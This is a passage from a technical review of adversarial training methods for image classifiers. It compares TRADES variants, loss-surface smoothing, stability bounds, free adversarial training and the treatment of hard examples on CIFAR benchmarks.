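A method can balance accuracy and robustness well without being built to make the robustness loss easier to optimise. HAT, which is designed to stop training from pushing the decision boundary unnecessarily far from the data, reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In the same set of experiments, MER reached 47.8% under AutoAttack and FAIT 46.8%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. HAT ran on its original code, so other training details may have contributed to its result, and it did worse than both methods on CIFAR-100.

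### Choosing λ and the epoch

Wu and colleagues compared values of λ on the same CIFAR-10 test images that they used for the final results. This inflates every method's accuracy a little, and can inflate FAIT's and MER's more because they have extra settings to choose. For FAIT, they tried saving the partly attacked image after each of the first nine attack steps, with λ = 12. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 48.5% to 49.4%, without a clear pattern, and averaged 49.0%, about 0.4 points above the best TRADES result. The setting they chose led by roughly twice as much. All nine versions beat TRADES at the same λ, so selection probably explains only part of FAIT's lead.

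Choosing the epoch by PGD accuracy carries a different risk. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-style TRADES baselines on CIFAR-100 and chose checkpoints by PGD-10. Two runs with λ = 3 differed only in their random seeds:

| Run | Clean images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
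| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

Someone comparing these runs by PGD-10 would choose the one with half the real robustness. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced that run's accuracy to 12.2% by itself, a clear sign of gradient masking. In an unstable run, Li and colleagues found epochs in which the network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones. The training attack no longer made predictions worse, although other attacks still could.

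This problem was common when the weight λ was low and batches were small. With λ = 3, it affected all ten runs with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with 256 and none with 512. With λ = 6, it affected at most one run in ten. Wu and colleagues used batches of 512 and got their best results at λ = 9 or above, so the problem probably didn't affect their main comparison. But their learning rate was four times higher, and Li and colleagues found that higher rates make the problem more likely.

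Even without such a failure, the measured gain depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, FAIT improved on TRADES with weight perturbation by 1.3 points under 100-step PGD but by 0.8 under AutoAttack. MER gained 1.6 points under PGD but only 0.4, about a quarter as much, under AutoAttack. Combining the two methods gained 2.1 points under PGD and 0.9 under AutoAttack.

### Other tests of entropy and label smoothing

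No one appears to have independently replicated FAIT. The closest test of MER is an earlier experiment in which Jin and colleagues added an entropy reward to TRADES with λ = 3. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.8%, while accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 46.7% to 46.4%. Wu and colleagues likewise found that MER improved accuracy but not robustness at low λ. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.0% and accuracy under PGD from 22.6% to 25.3%. Jin and colleagues did not test these networks with AutoAttack, and they did not use early stopping, so part of the improvement could come from a reduction in robust overfitting.

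Their experiments with plain PGD training show the same dependence on the test attack. They compared the entropy reward with label smoothing, which trains the network to give the wrong classes some probability. The table shows the gains on CIFAR-10 in percentage points. The PGD and C&W attacks both took 40 steps, but C&W compares the correct class directly with the wrong ones.

| Addition to PGD training | Gain under PGD | Gain under C&W |
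|---|---|---|
| Entropy reward, ResNet-18 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| Label smoothing, ResNet-18 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Entropy reward, WideResNet | +7.5 | +4.2 |

A likely reason is that, as Robey and colleagues found, cross-entropy attacks can raise the loss without causing a mistake when a network spreads its predictions over many classes.

With a weaker training attack, softer predictions can produce almost entirely false robustness. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on one-step attacks that began from a large random shift. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from zero to about 75% as they increased label smoothing until the target for the correct class was 0.25. They attribute this to a loss surface that is smooth only close to the training images, which hides the directions in which the network is still vulnerable. The effect was much smaller when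 they trained with ten attack steps, which supports Wu and colleagues' decision to keep the ten-step attack.

If MER works by limiting how closely the model fits the training data, that would explain why clean accuracy rose at every λ. It would also be consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that a larger network needed a smaller entropy reward on CIFAR-10 than they had used for ResNet-18. Neither observation rules out easier optimisation as the explanation.

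### Redesigning the KL loss

Other researchers have changed the KL loss itself. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that it has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

¼ · Σ w_jk · (Δ_jk − Δ′_jk)² − Σ p_j · ln p′_j

The first sum, the squared term, runs over pairs of classes j and k. Δ_jk is the gap between their raw scores on the clean image, Δ′_jk is the gap on the attacked image, and the weight w_jk is the product of the two clean probabilities. The second sum is a cross-entropy that uses the clean prediction p as the target for the attacked prediction p′. In ordinary KL training, the squared term updates the network only through the clean image, and the cross-entropy updates it only through the attacked image.

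Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, changed this formula step by step. They let the squared term act on both images, then flattened its weights by raising them to the power 0.4, and finally computed the weights from class averages instead of single images. Their baseline was a strong version of TRADES on CIFAR-100:

| Loss | Clean images | AutoAttack |
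|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| KL in its two-part form | 62.5% | 30.2% |
| Squared term acts on both images | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Flatter weights | 64.2% | 31.7% |
| Flatter weights from class averages | 65.8% | 31.9% |

The top two rows have identical gradients, so the small differences between them give a rough idea of the noise. Most of the gain in robustness comes from flattening the weights. With two classes, a prediction of 0.95 has a weight of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5. Raising these weights to the power 0.4 gives 0.30 and 0.57, so confident predictions count for relatively more.

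Both weights also increase, so the squared term is larger for the same predictions. FAIT and MER lower the robustness loss and this change raises part of it, yet all three can improve robustness. How the loss distributes its gradients seems to matter more than its overall level.

Cui and colleagues justify the new loss partly as easier to optimise, but their direct test of convergence used distillation, where one network learns to imitate another. For adversarial training, they argue that wrong predictions on hard images produce misleading weights, and that using class averages corrects them. Every setting of the new loss they tried gave more robustness than the KL baseline, with AutoAttack accuracies between 31.0% and 31.9%. When they trained with millions of generated images and changed only the loss, robustness rose by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The improvement holds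 up under AutoAttack, but its cause has not been established.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

If optimisation becomes easier, training should reach a lower value of the same objective. Testing this would require scoring every network with the unsplit TRADES loss, at one fixed λ and under one strong attack, because one network's split loss is not comparable with another's unsplit loss. The experiment should first rescale each network's outputs so that all networks have the same average entropy on clean images, because lower confidence alone reduces the KL divergence.

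One group of networks could train with MER's entropy reward until the learning rate drops at epoch 75, then finish with ordinary TRADES. Another could use the reward only after the drop, when robust overfitting usually begins. If the reward makes good parameters easier to find, using it early should lower the TRADES loss on training images and raise robust accuracy on both training and new images. If it mainly regularises, using it late should bring most of the gain, with a higher training loss and a smaller robust generalisation gap.

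FAIT needs a different control. It should train on the same clean, partly attacked and fully attacked images but keep the direct penalty between the clean and fully attacked predictions. If this control matched FAIT, the gain would come from the extra image rather than from splitting the penalty. Each method should have its own search over λ.

λ and the epoch should be chosen on held-out images, using an attack with a gradient-free component, and the test set should be kept for the final measurement. Three runs are also too few for effects this small. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.25 points, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 0.20 points with three runs each and 0.11 with ten. With ten runs each, a half-point difference, such as MER's lead over TRADES, would be reasonably clear.

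## Does smoothing the outer problem help?

FAIT and MER change the loss that training minimises. Several other methods target the loss surface, which gives the loss for every setting of the model's parameters. Training moves downhill on this surface, and attacks make it rougher, so these methods are designed to smooth it or help the optimiser handle the roughness.

### How attacks change the loss surface

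*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model that has one parameter, θ, and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). The clean input is x = 1, and an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can change it to any x′ between 0.4 and 1.6. The loss is highest at x′ = 0.4 if θ is negative and at x′ = 1.6 if θ is positive. As θ rises past 0, the worst-case input therefore jumps from 0.4 to 1.6, and the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. Without an attack, the slope at θ = 0 is 0.5 and doesn't jump.

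With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can choose any x′ between −0.2 and 2.2. A negative θ no longer helps, because the attacker can make the input negative too. The slope is now −0.1 to the left of zero and 1.1 to the right, so the lowest point is θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that linear classifiers with three or more classes fail in the same way once the budget is large enough, because setting every weight to zero then minimises the worst-case loss.

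For deep networks, they assume that the ordinary loss is smooth and show that the gradients of the worst-case loss at two parameter settings can differ by up to

L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx

The first term vanishes as the two settings get closer, but the second remains because the attack can still switch between alterations up to 2ε apart. L_θx measures how fast the gradient changes with the input. On a smooth surface, gradient descent eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, but under attack the theory guarantees only that gradients much larger than 2εL_θx are rare.

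Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found problems both early and late in training. During the first 2,000 updates, larger adversarial budgets gave smaller gradients, and the parameters stayed near their starting values. One possible cause is dead units, which output zero for every input, attacked or not. If all the units in a layer die, the network gives every image the same output and the earlier layers stop learning. This usually happens in narrow networks trained with a large budget.

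Gradients in the last 2,000 updates were larger at larger budgets and almost zero in ordinary training. The surface was also more sharply curved at larger budgets. Small parameter changes along the sharpest direction altered the attacks greatly, while equal changes in a random direction hardly altered them. This supports the idea that sudden switches in the attack make the surface rough.

### Raising the budget gradually

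To get past the flat starting region, Liu and colleagues raise the budget from zero during training, either in a straight line or along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10, both schedules reach the usual 8 levels halfway through, at epoch 100 of 200. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, with robust accuracy under whichever of five attacks was strongest:

| Network and data | Budget | Clean images | Strongest attack |
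|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | Constant | 98.4% | 80.4% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | Linear | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 71.8% | 41.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 76.4% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 81.5% | 44.3% |

The ResNet-18 gains 1.6 points of robust accuracy, while VGG gains mostly clean accuracy. These results come from final checkpoints, and the scheduled networks spent only half as long training against the full attack, so some of the gain may come from reduced robust overfitting. Pang and colleagues found no benefit when they raised the budget over the first 10 to 20 epochs. Liu and colleagues also combined the predictions of three networks saved during one run. This raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy to 49.0% with a constant budget and 49.3% with the linear schedule, so the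 schedule added little when predictions were combined.

The schedule helps more when training would otherwise fail. Very narrow networks trained on handwritten digits did not learn with a constant budget but did well with either schedule. Gradually raising the learning rate was a poor substitute because some of those runs still failed. In these cases, an easier start lets the optimiser find robust parameters it would otherwise miss.

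### Limiting large gradients

Dabouei and colleagues address noisy gradients. On CIFAR-10, the average length of an example's gradient rose from 4.3 in ordinary training to 10.0 in adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels, and the variance rose from 118 to 185.

Their optimiser, ENGM (example-normalised gradient descent with momentum), limits each example's gradient g to a maximum length α by multiplying it by

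min(α/‖g‖, 1)

With α = 5, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 5 and a gradient of length 2 stays as it is. ENGM then averages the gradients and applies momentum as usual. Capping the gradient lengths limits the variance to 4α².

According to the theory that Dabouei and colleagues use, the convergence bound for standard momentum is proportional to the gradient variance σ². Normalising the average gradient of each batch makes the bound proportional to σ instead. They prove that the bound for ENGM is proportional to α, whatever the variance. But in their experiments, very small values of α reduced both clean and robust accuracy, much as a very low learning rate would.

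As well as reducing noise, ENGM's limit on gradients gives hard examples less influence, which changes the solution the optimiser moves towards. Suppose one hard example has a gradient of 20 and four others each have a gradient of −5. These sum to zero, so ordinary gradient descent would make no update. With α = 5, the hard example contributes only 5, so the sum is −15 and the update favours the other four.

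Dabouei and colleagues compared optimisers on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Treatment of gradients | Clean images | 20-step PGD, best checkpoint | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard momentum | 84.7% | 50.9% | 46.8% |
| Limit on the batch average | 84.0% | 51.9% | 47.6% |
| Same length for every example | 82.9% | 50.1% | 46.5% |
| ENGM, fast version | 84.4% | 52.2% | 48.1% |
| ENGM | 83.4% | 53.0% | 49.2% |

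ENGM improves accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points over standard momentum. Giving every gradient the same length slightly reduces robustness, which suggests that small gradients should stay small. ENGM also raises the robust accuracy of TRADES from 47.9% to 50.1%. This is a larger gain than FAIT or MER achieved over TRADES in Wu and colleagues' experiments, although the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

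Each ENGM update took about eight times as long as a standard one, because it needs a separate gradient for every example. The fast version estimates each gradient's length from the gradient with respect to the image, and took 25% longer than the standard optimiser.

Two findings support the claim that ENGM eases optimisation. It was slightly worse than standard momentum when there was no attack, and its advantage grew with the size of the perturbations. But it also reduced robust overfitting, as a regulariser would. Accuracy under PGD fell from 50.9% at the best checkpoint to 44.2% at the end with standard momentum, compared with a fall from 52.2% to 48.8% with the fast version of ENGM. It is unclear from the test results alone whether ENGM helps by easing optimisation or by regularising.

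### Perturbing the weights

*Adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP) makes the outer problem harder on purpose. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss ρ(w) at the current weights w. AWP minimises the highest loss that an attacker could cause by also moving the weights a small distance:

min over w of [ max over v of ρ(w + v) ]

Since v can be zero, this objective is never lower than the original one. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced the method, which adds three operations to the usual training step:

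1. after attacking the images, shift the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch;
2. compute the gradient at the shifted weights;
3. undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

The shift in each layer is typically at most 0.5% of the length of that layer's weight vector. The method adds about 8% to the training time.

AWP favours flat regions of the loss surface. For example, suppose a narrow valley has loss 10w² and a wide valley has loss 0.1 + w², where w is the distance from the bottom. The narrow valley has the lower minimum, 0 rather than 0.1. But if an attacker can move the weight by 0.2 from the bottom, the worst loss is 0.4 in the narrow valley and 0.14 in the wide one. New images give a slightly different loss surface from the training images, so a flat region should be safer.

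On CIFAR-10, AWP raised a ResNet-18's best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%. It also helped under AutoAttack, raising a wide residual network's accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% with standard PGD training and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES.

The paper supports AWP with a bound on the expected robust error when the weights move at random. The bound has three terms: the training error, the rise in error that the movement causes, and a term that depends on the size of the movement relative to the weights. AWP targets the second term, but the third can be far larger than one, the highest possible error rate. It comes to several thousand for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, 50,000 training images and a total movement of 0.5%. The bound therefore adds little to the experimental evidence for AWP.

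### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses the averaged network for testing. In its usual form, averaging does not affect the training updates, but it can still produce better weights. If a weight keeps jumping between 0.8 and 1.2 around a minimum at 1, its average is close to 1. Averaging could therefore correct for the large gradients that Liu and colleagues saw at the end of training.

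Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared weight perturbation, weight averaging and many other methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-18. AutoAugment applies varied random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the training images:

| Training | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, early stopping |
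|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| AWP | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| AutoAugment | 52.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Weight averaging | 90.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |

AWP acts mainly as a regulariser. Models trained with it fit the training attacks much less closely than models from standard training, but do better on test images. AutoAugment, which does not perturb the weights, shows almost the same pattern. With early stopping, both methods improve on standard training by only about one point.

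With weight averaging, by contrast, the network fits the training attacks as closely as the standard one does. It scores 2.8 points higher on test images at the end of training and 1.6 points higher with early stopping. We would expect both results if averaging removed noise from the optimiser's path, but averaging alone does not prevent robust overfitting. The test set had only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or less between methods are uncertain.

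### Does flatness explain the gains?

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness as the rise in robust loss when they moved the weights at random. Across all their networks, this rise had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images. The correlation was only 0.54 when they moved the weights in the worst direction, although that is the kind of movement AWP trains against.

A lower robust loss does not necessarily mean higher robust accuracy. Label smoothing made the loss surface almost twice as flat by the random measure but raised robust accuracy at the end of training by only 1.6 points. Weight averaging raised it more without making the surface flatter by that measure.

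Curvature is an even less reliable guide to robustness. Stutz and colleagues rescaled a network's weights without affecting its robustness, and the largest curvature changed from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the direction of the rescaling. They also found no correlation between largest curvature and robustness across networks. Liu and colleagues used the same measure to show that larger budgets produce sharper minima. This may be a real difficulty for the optimiser, but it cannot by itself explain poor robustness on new images.

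Flatness is also not enough for robustness if the network has learned too little. In the AWP experiments, early stopping gave the flattest surface of the methods compared but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had not fitted the training attacks well enough. Similarly, when the weight perturbation was too large, the surface became very flat and the robust generalisation gap shrank, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

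### How one training example can matter more

Stability theory offers another reason why a rough surface might harm robustness on new data. It compares two models whose training sets differ in just one example. If the models always end up close together, no single example has much influence, and the average loss on new data cannot be much higher than on the training data.

If the loss is smooth and convex and the steps are small enough, an update on an example that both training sets share never moves the two models further apart. Only an update on the example that differs can, and that example comes up about once in n updates. Each such update adds at most 2αL to the distance between the models, where α is the step size and L bounds how fast the loss changes with the parameters.

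Under attack, even a training step on a shared example can move the two models apart. In the one-parameter example with a budget of 0.6, suppose the models are at θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01. They face different attacks, so their gradients are about 0.8 and 0.2. A step of size 0.1 moves them to about −0.07 and −0.03, which doubles the distance between them. Without an attack, the same step would bring them slightly closer together.

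Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, add up these effects over a whole training run. For a convex loss, the expected gap between the worst-case loss on new data and on training data is at most

L · (2εL_θx + 2L/n) · Σα_t

where Σα_t is the sum of all the step sizes. The term 2L/n comes from the example that differs and shrinks as the training set grows. The term 2εL_θx comes from the switching attacks on shared examples and does not shrink with more data. Both contributions grow with further training, while the error from incomplete optimisation falls. The theory therefore allows better optimisation to make a model worse on new data.

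Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some losses, the distance between the two models grows at least as fast as ε√T over T steps. A tighter proof would therefore not remove the problem for those losses.

### Removing the attack term

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, change the outer problem so that the attack term disappears from the bound. They add a penalty to the adversarial loss h(w) that keeps the weights w near a second set of weights u:

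h(w) + (p/2)‖w − u‖²

The algorithm takes several steps on w, moves u part of the way towards w, and repeats. If p is large enough, the penalty makes the problem for w strongly convex, or bowl-shaped. Changing one of n training examples then moves the exact solution by at most 2L/(np). The penalty doesn't change the best overall solutions, because it is zero when w and u are equal.

This is a clearer case of smoothing the outer problem than AWP, because it keeps the original objective. The update of u is a form of weight averaging, but the average also guides training, much as the averaged network does in ReBAT. The method reduced robust overfitting in the experiments, but its guarantee requires solving each problem for w almost exactly.

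### What the bounds cannot establish

The actual gap may be much smaller than an upper bound allows. If L and L_θx were both 1 and ε were 8/255, the bound of Xiao, Fan and colleagues would allow a gap of 1 after 160 steps of size 0.1, which is less than half an epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. These constants are invented, but they illustrate how quickly such a bound can become too loose to be useful.

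The bound also does not explain when robust overfitting begins. It grows fastest while the learning rate is high, but in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments, networks overfitted only after the rate dropped. The bound allows a large gap without requiring one, so these results are consistent with it, but something else must determine the timing.

Deep networks do not have convex losses, and bounds that don't assume convexity usually need step sizes that shrink very fast. The standard result for ordinary training, which *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, requires the step size at update t to be at most c/t for some constant c. In practice, people often keep the step size constant for tens of thousands of updates.

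Recent work has extended the theory without removing these limits. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) covers training spread over a network of machines and again finds that the bound grows with ε and the sum of the step sizes, but it also assumes convex losses. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers the momentum that most trainers use, but it assumes smooth losses, and attacks make the loss non-smooth.

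The usual definition of stability also considers the worst possible training sets and test examples, however unlikely. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that stability is usually intractable to compute directly for deep networks, and proposes quantities that researchers can certify from the actual training sample.

### Updating the attack and the model together

Free adversarial training updates the model during the attack instead of waiting for the attack to finish. It starts from a random alteration of each image in a batch and repeats the following m times:

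1. compute the gradients for the parameters and the alterations in a single backward pass;
2. update the parameters to lower the loss;
3. update the alterations to raise it.

For each parameter update, PGD-10 training needs eleven backward passes, ten for the attack and one for the update itself, while free training needs only one.

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, derive bounds for both methods without assuming convexity. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds on the gap after T updates are

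standard: (T/n)^(a/(a+1))

free: T^(b/(b+1)) / n

where a and b depend on the smoothness of the loss and the step sizes. If T and n are both 50,000, the standard bound is 1. The free bound is about 0.004 if b is 1, but 0.34 if b is 9. With the same smoothness and step-size constants, b is at least as large as a and grows with m, so the advantage can be much smaller than the formulas suggest.

Cheng and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels and tested them with PGD:

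| Training | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| One-step | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Free, m = 8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 |

Free training has a much smaller gap, as the theory predicts, and is also more robust on test images. But the bounds do not predict the differences between the other rows. The bounds for one-step and free training are similar, while the measured gaps are very different. The bound for free training also gets looser as m increases, but the measured gap shrinks. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on upper bounds and call for results about the actual gap in simpler models.

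Most of the reduction in the gap comes from a worse fit to the training images. The comparison also disadvantages PGD-10 training, which ran for 200 epochs and had overfitted badly by the end. The results for TRADES are clearer. A free version reduced the gap on the same task from 35.3 to 11.4 points, but its robust accuracy on test images was 49.8%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary TRADES.

Free TRADES did better when the budget limited the total length of the alteration instead of the change to each pixel, raising robust accuracy on test images from 66.3% to 68.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.6% to 40.0% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy on training images fell on both datasets, so the gain came from fitting the training attacks less closely rather than from minimising the training loss better.

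## Should a model fit its hardest examples?

Free training fits all the training attacks less closely, but a trainer could do this only for certain images. Some images are much harder to fit under attack than others, and researchers disagree about whether fitting the hardest ones benefits a model.

### A score for difficulty

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, rank training images by their loss under attack, averaged over all epochs. The difficulty of an image x is

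d(x) = P(loss of x > loss of z) + ½ · P(loss of x = loss of z)

where z is a random image from the training set. The score is a percentile: an image with a higher average loss than 45,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images scores about 0.9. A score near 1 means a hard image, as in the paper's text. The labels on its sample pictures run the other way.

The ranking of images by difficulty depends little on the network. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a much larger network changed an image's score by 0.04 on average, while replacing clean images with PGD examples changed it by 0.17. The easiest images in a class look alike, while the hardest are unusual or ambiguous, and a few have the wrong label.

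### Training on easy or hard images alone

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against PGD on three sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images: the easiest, a random selection and the hardest. Each set had 1,000 images from each class. The network trained on the easiest images did not lose robustness on test images as training went on. The one trained on random images overfitted in the usual way, and the one trained on the hardest images did little better than guessing.

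Poor optimisation could have caused that last failure, so they trained on the hardest images for up to 600 epochs, until training converged. They also tried lower learning rates and the Adam optimiser. Accuracy on test images stayed close to chance every time, which suggests overfitting rather than poor optimisation.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, made a similar comparison with a larger network and several budgets. They measured difficulty by how often the network misclassified an image during training. Accuracy on test images was:

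| Training budget | Clean, 10,000 easiest | Clean, 10,000 hardest | Under attack, 10,000 easiest | Under attack, 10,000 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |
| 2 levels | 75.7% | 45.5% | 62.0% | 22.5% |
| 4 levels | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.5% | 9.0% |
| 8 levels | 61.6% | 19.9% | 39.6% | 8.7% |

In adversarial training, the hardest images become useless as the perturbation budget grows. Wrong labels cannot be the main problem, because the same images are almost as useful as the easiest ones in ordinary training.

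The same pattern appears when a network trains on all the images. Liu and colleagues split the training set into ten groups by difficulty. Early in training, the loss fell fastest on the easiest group. Later it fell fastest on the hardest groups, while robust accuracy on test images got worse. Lee and colleagues found that this shift happened when the learning rate dropped, as the game account of overfitting predicts. The timing alone does not prove that fitting hard images caused the drop in robust accuracy, but the experiments with subsets make it more likely.

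### What the theory proves

Lee and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why attacks affect hard images most. If inputs have about the same length, the gradient from an input at distance d on the correct side of the boundary is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(d − ε)), where ε is the attack budget. With no attack, this is 0.38 for a hard input at distance 0.5 and 0.05 for an easy one at distance 3. With a budget of 1, the values are 0.62 and 0.12. The attack therefore increases the hard input's gradient much more. They prove that the gap between the two gradients widens whenever ε is less than the average of the two distances.

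A theorem by Liu and colleagues concerns robustness on new data. Each input is

x = y · r · η + noise

where the label y is +1 or −1, η is a direction of length 1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate. The data come from several groups with different values of r. When r is small, the two classes lie close together and the group is hard. The attacker can move an input by a total distance of ε.

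The classifier trains by logistic regression on n inputs from one group. The theorem assumes that the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, and that a linear classifier can separate the training examples even under attack. Gradient descent then converges to the direction with the widest margin. With high probability, its robust error on the whole mixture is

R = Σ p_k · Φ(r_k · g − ε)

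where p_k is the share of group k, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t, and g measures how closely the learned direction matches η. The value of g rises with the r of the training group, so training on an easier group gives a lower robust error.

Suppose there are two equally common groups with r = 1 and r = 3, and g is 0.9 after training on the easy group and 0.6 after training on the hard one. With ε = 0.5, the robust errors are 18% and 28%. Without an attack, they are 9% and 16%, so the attack widens the gap. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap always grows with ε, but their proof assumes that the robust error is below 50% in every group, which may not hold even if the training data are separable.

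In this theorem, gradient descent solves both training problems completely, so the difference in robustness cannot come from poor optimisation. But the theorem compares the results of training on each group of examples separately, so it does not show whether adding hard examples to easy ones does harm.

For nonlinear models that fit their training attacks well, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change with its input. The bound is higher for harder examples, larger attack budgets and lower training loss. Nobody can compute the exact constant for a network as large as ResNet-18, so Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound on it. At ε = 8/255, this estimate was 145,000 after training on the easiest images, 936,000 on random images and 5,670,000 on the hardest.

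These differences are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence about robustness. The estimates may be loose, and rescaling a network's outputs changes its Lipschitz constant without changing its robustness.

### Memorising hard images

Lee and colleagues argue that a network can fit hard images under attack only by memorising them. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, then attacked both on those 5,000 images. Robust accuracy was close to 100% for the network that had trained on them and 0% for the one that had not. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of those images correctly under attack.

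The 0% partly reflects how the images were chosen, since an image counts as hard because networks keep getting it wrong. A test with random labels is more informative. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels lowered clean accuracy at the end of training from 86.8% to 82.3%, but robust accuracy only from 46.1% to 45.7%. The correct labels of these images therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness. Leaving the images out raised robust accuracy to 48.8%.

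To explain this, Lee and colleagues propose a model with three kinds of feature. Normal examples have a robust feature, which survives the attack, and many non-robust features, which do not. Hard examples have the non-robust features and a "memorisation feature", which survives attacks on the training data but not on new data. After adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples, the weights on the robust and memorisation features are in the ratio m to n, so adding hard examples moves weight to a feature that fails on new data.

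They prove that robust accuracy then falls on both kinds of example, but the proof requires the classifier to have a fixed, nonzero bias b, a constant that it adds to every score. If b were zero, adding hard examples would not affect robust accuracy on normal ones, because only the sign of the score matters. The theorem also assumes that hard examples have no robust feature, so the experiments support the claim better than the proof does.

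### Removing the hardest images

If memorising hard images is harmful, removing them before it happens should help. Lee and colleagues trained a wide network on all of CIFAR-10 until epoch 90, ten epochs before the learning rate dropped, and then removed 10,000 images. They measured robustness with A³, an attack that adapts its own starting points and spends less effort on images it is unlikely to fool:

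| Images removed | Clean images | Under A³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the images raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing more images reduces robustness. The best cut-off also depends on the budget. With a budget of 2 levels, removing even the hardest tenth lowers robust accuracy from 83.0% to 82.7%.

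Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest images and added harder ones in stages. They found that robustness on test images kept improving up to the full training set if they stopped training early, so removing hard images outright was not the best choice.

Two differences may explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues removed the images only after the network had trained on them for 90 epochs, while the networks in the other experiment never saw the images left out. Liu and colleagues also kept the classes balanced. When Lee and colleagues kept the classes balanced too, using TRADES, most of the benefit disappeared. Removing the hardest tenth of all images raised robust accuracy from 54.1% to 54.6%, but removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.2%.

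### Softer labels for harder images

Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but ask the network to be less certain about them. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), counts how often the network misclassifies each clean training image up to epoch 90 and rescales the counts to a score s between 0 and 1. From then on, the target probability for the correct class is

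1 − (1 − λ) · s

and the wrong classes share the rest equally. In this formula, λ is the target for the hardest image, not the weight in TRADES. With λ = 0.5, the target is 1 for the easiest image, 0.75 for one with a score of 0.5, and 0.5 for the hardest.

They compared DPLS with removing the hardest tenth of the images and with uniform smoothing, which used about the same average target for every image. Accuracy under A³ was:

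| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD training | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-100, PGD training | CIFAR-100, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 51.8% | 54.1% | 27.4% | 28.1% |
| Hardest tenth removed | 52.6% | 54.6% | 28.1% | 29.0% |
| Uniform smoothing | 52.0% | 54.0% | 27.7% | 27.8% |
| DPLS | 54.0% | 55.2% | 29.3% | 29.7% |

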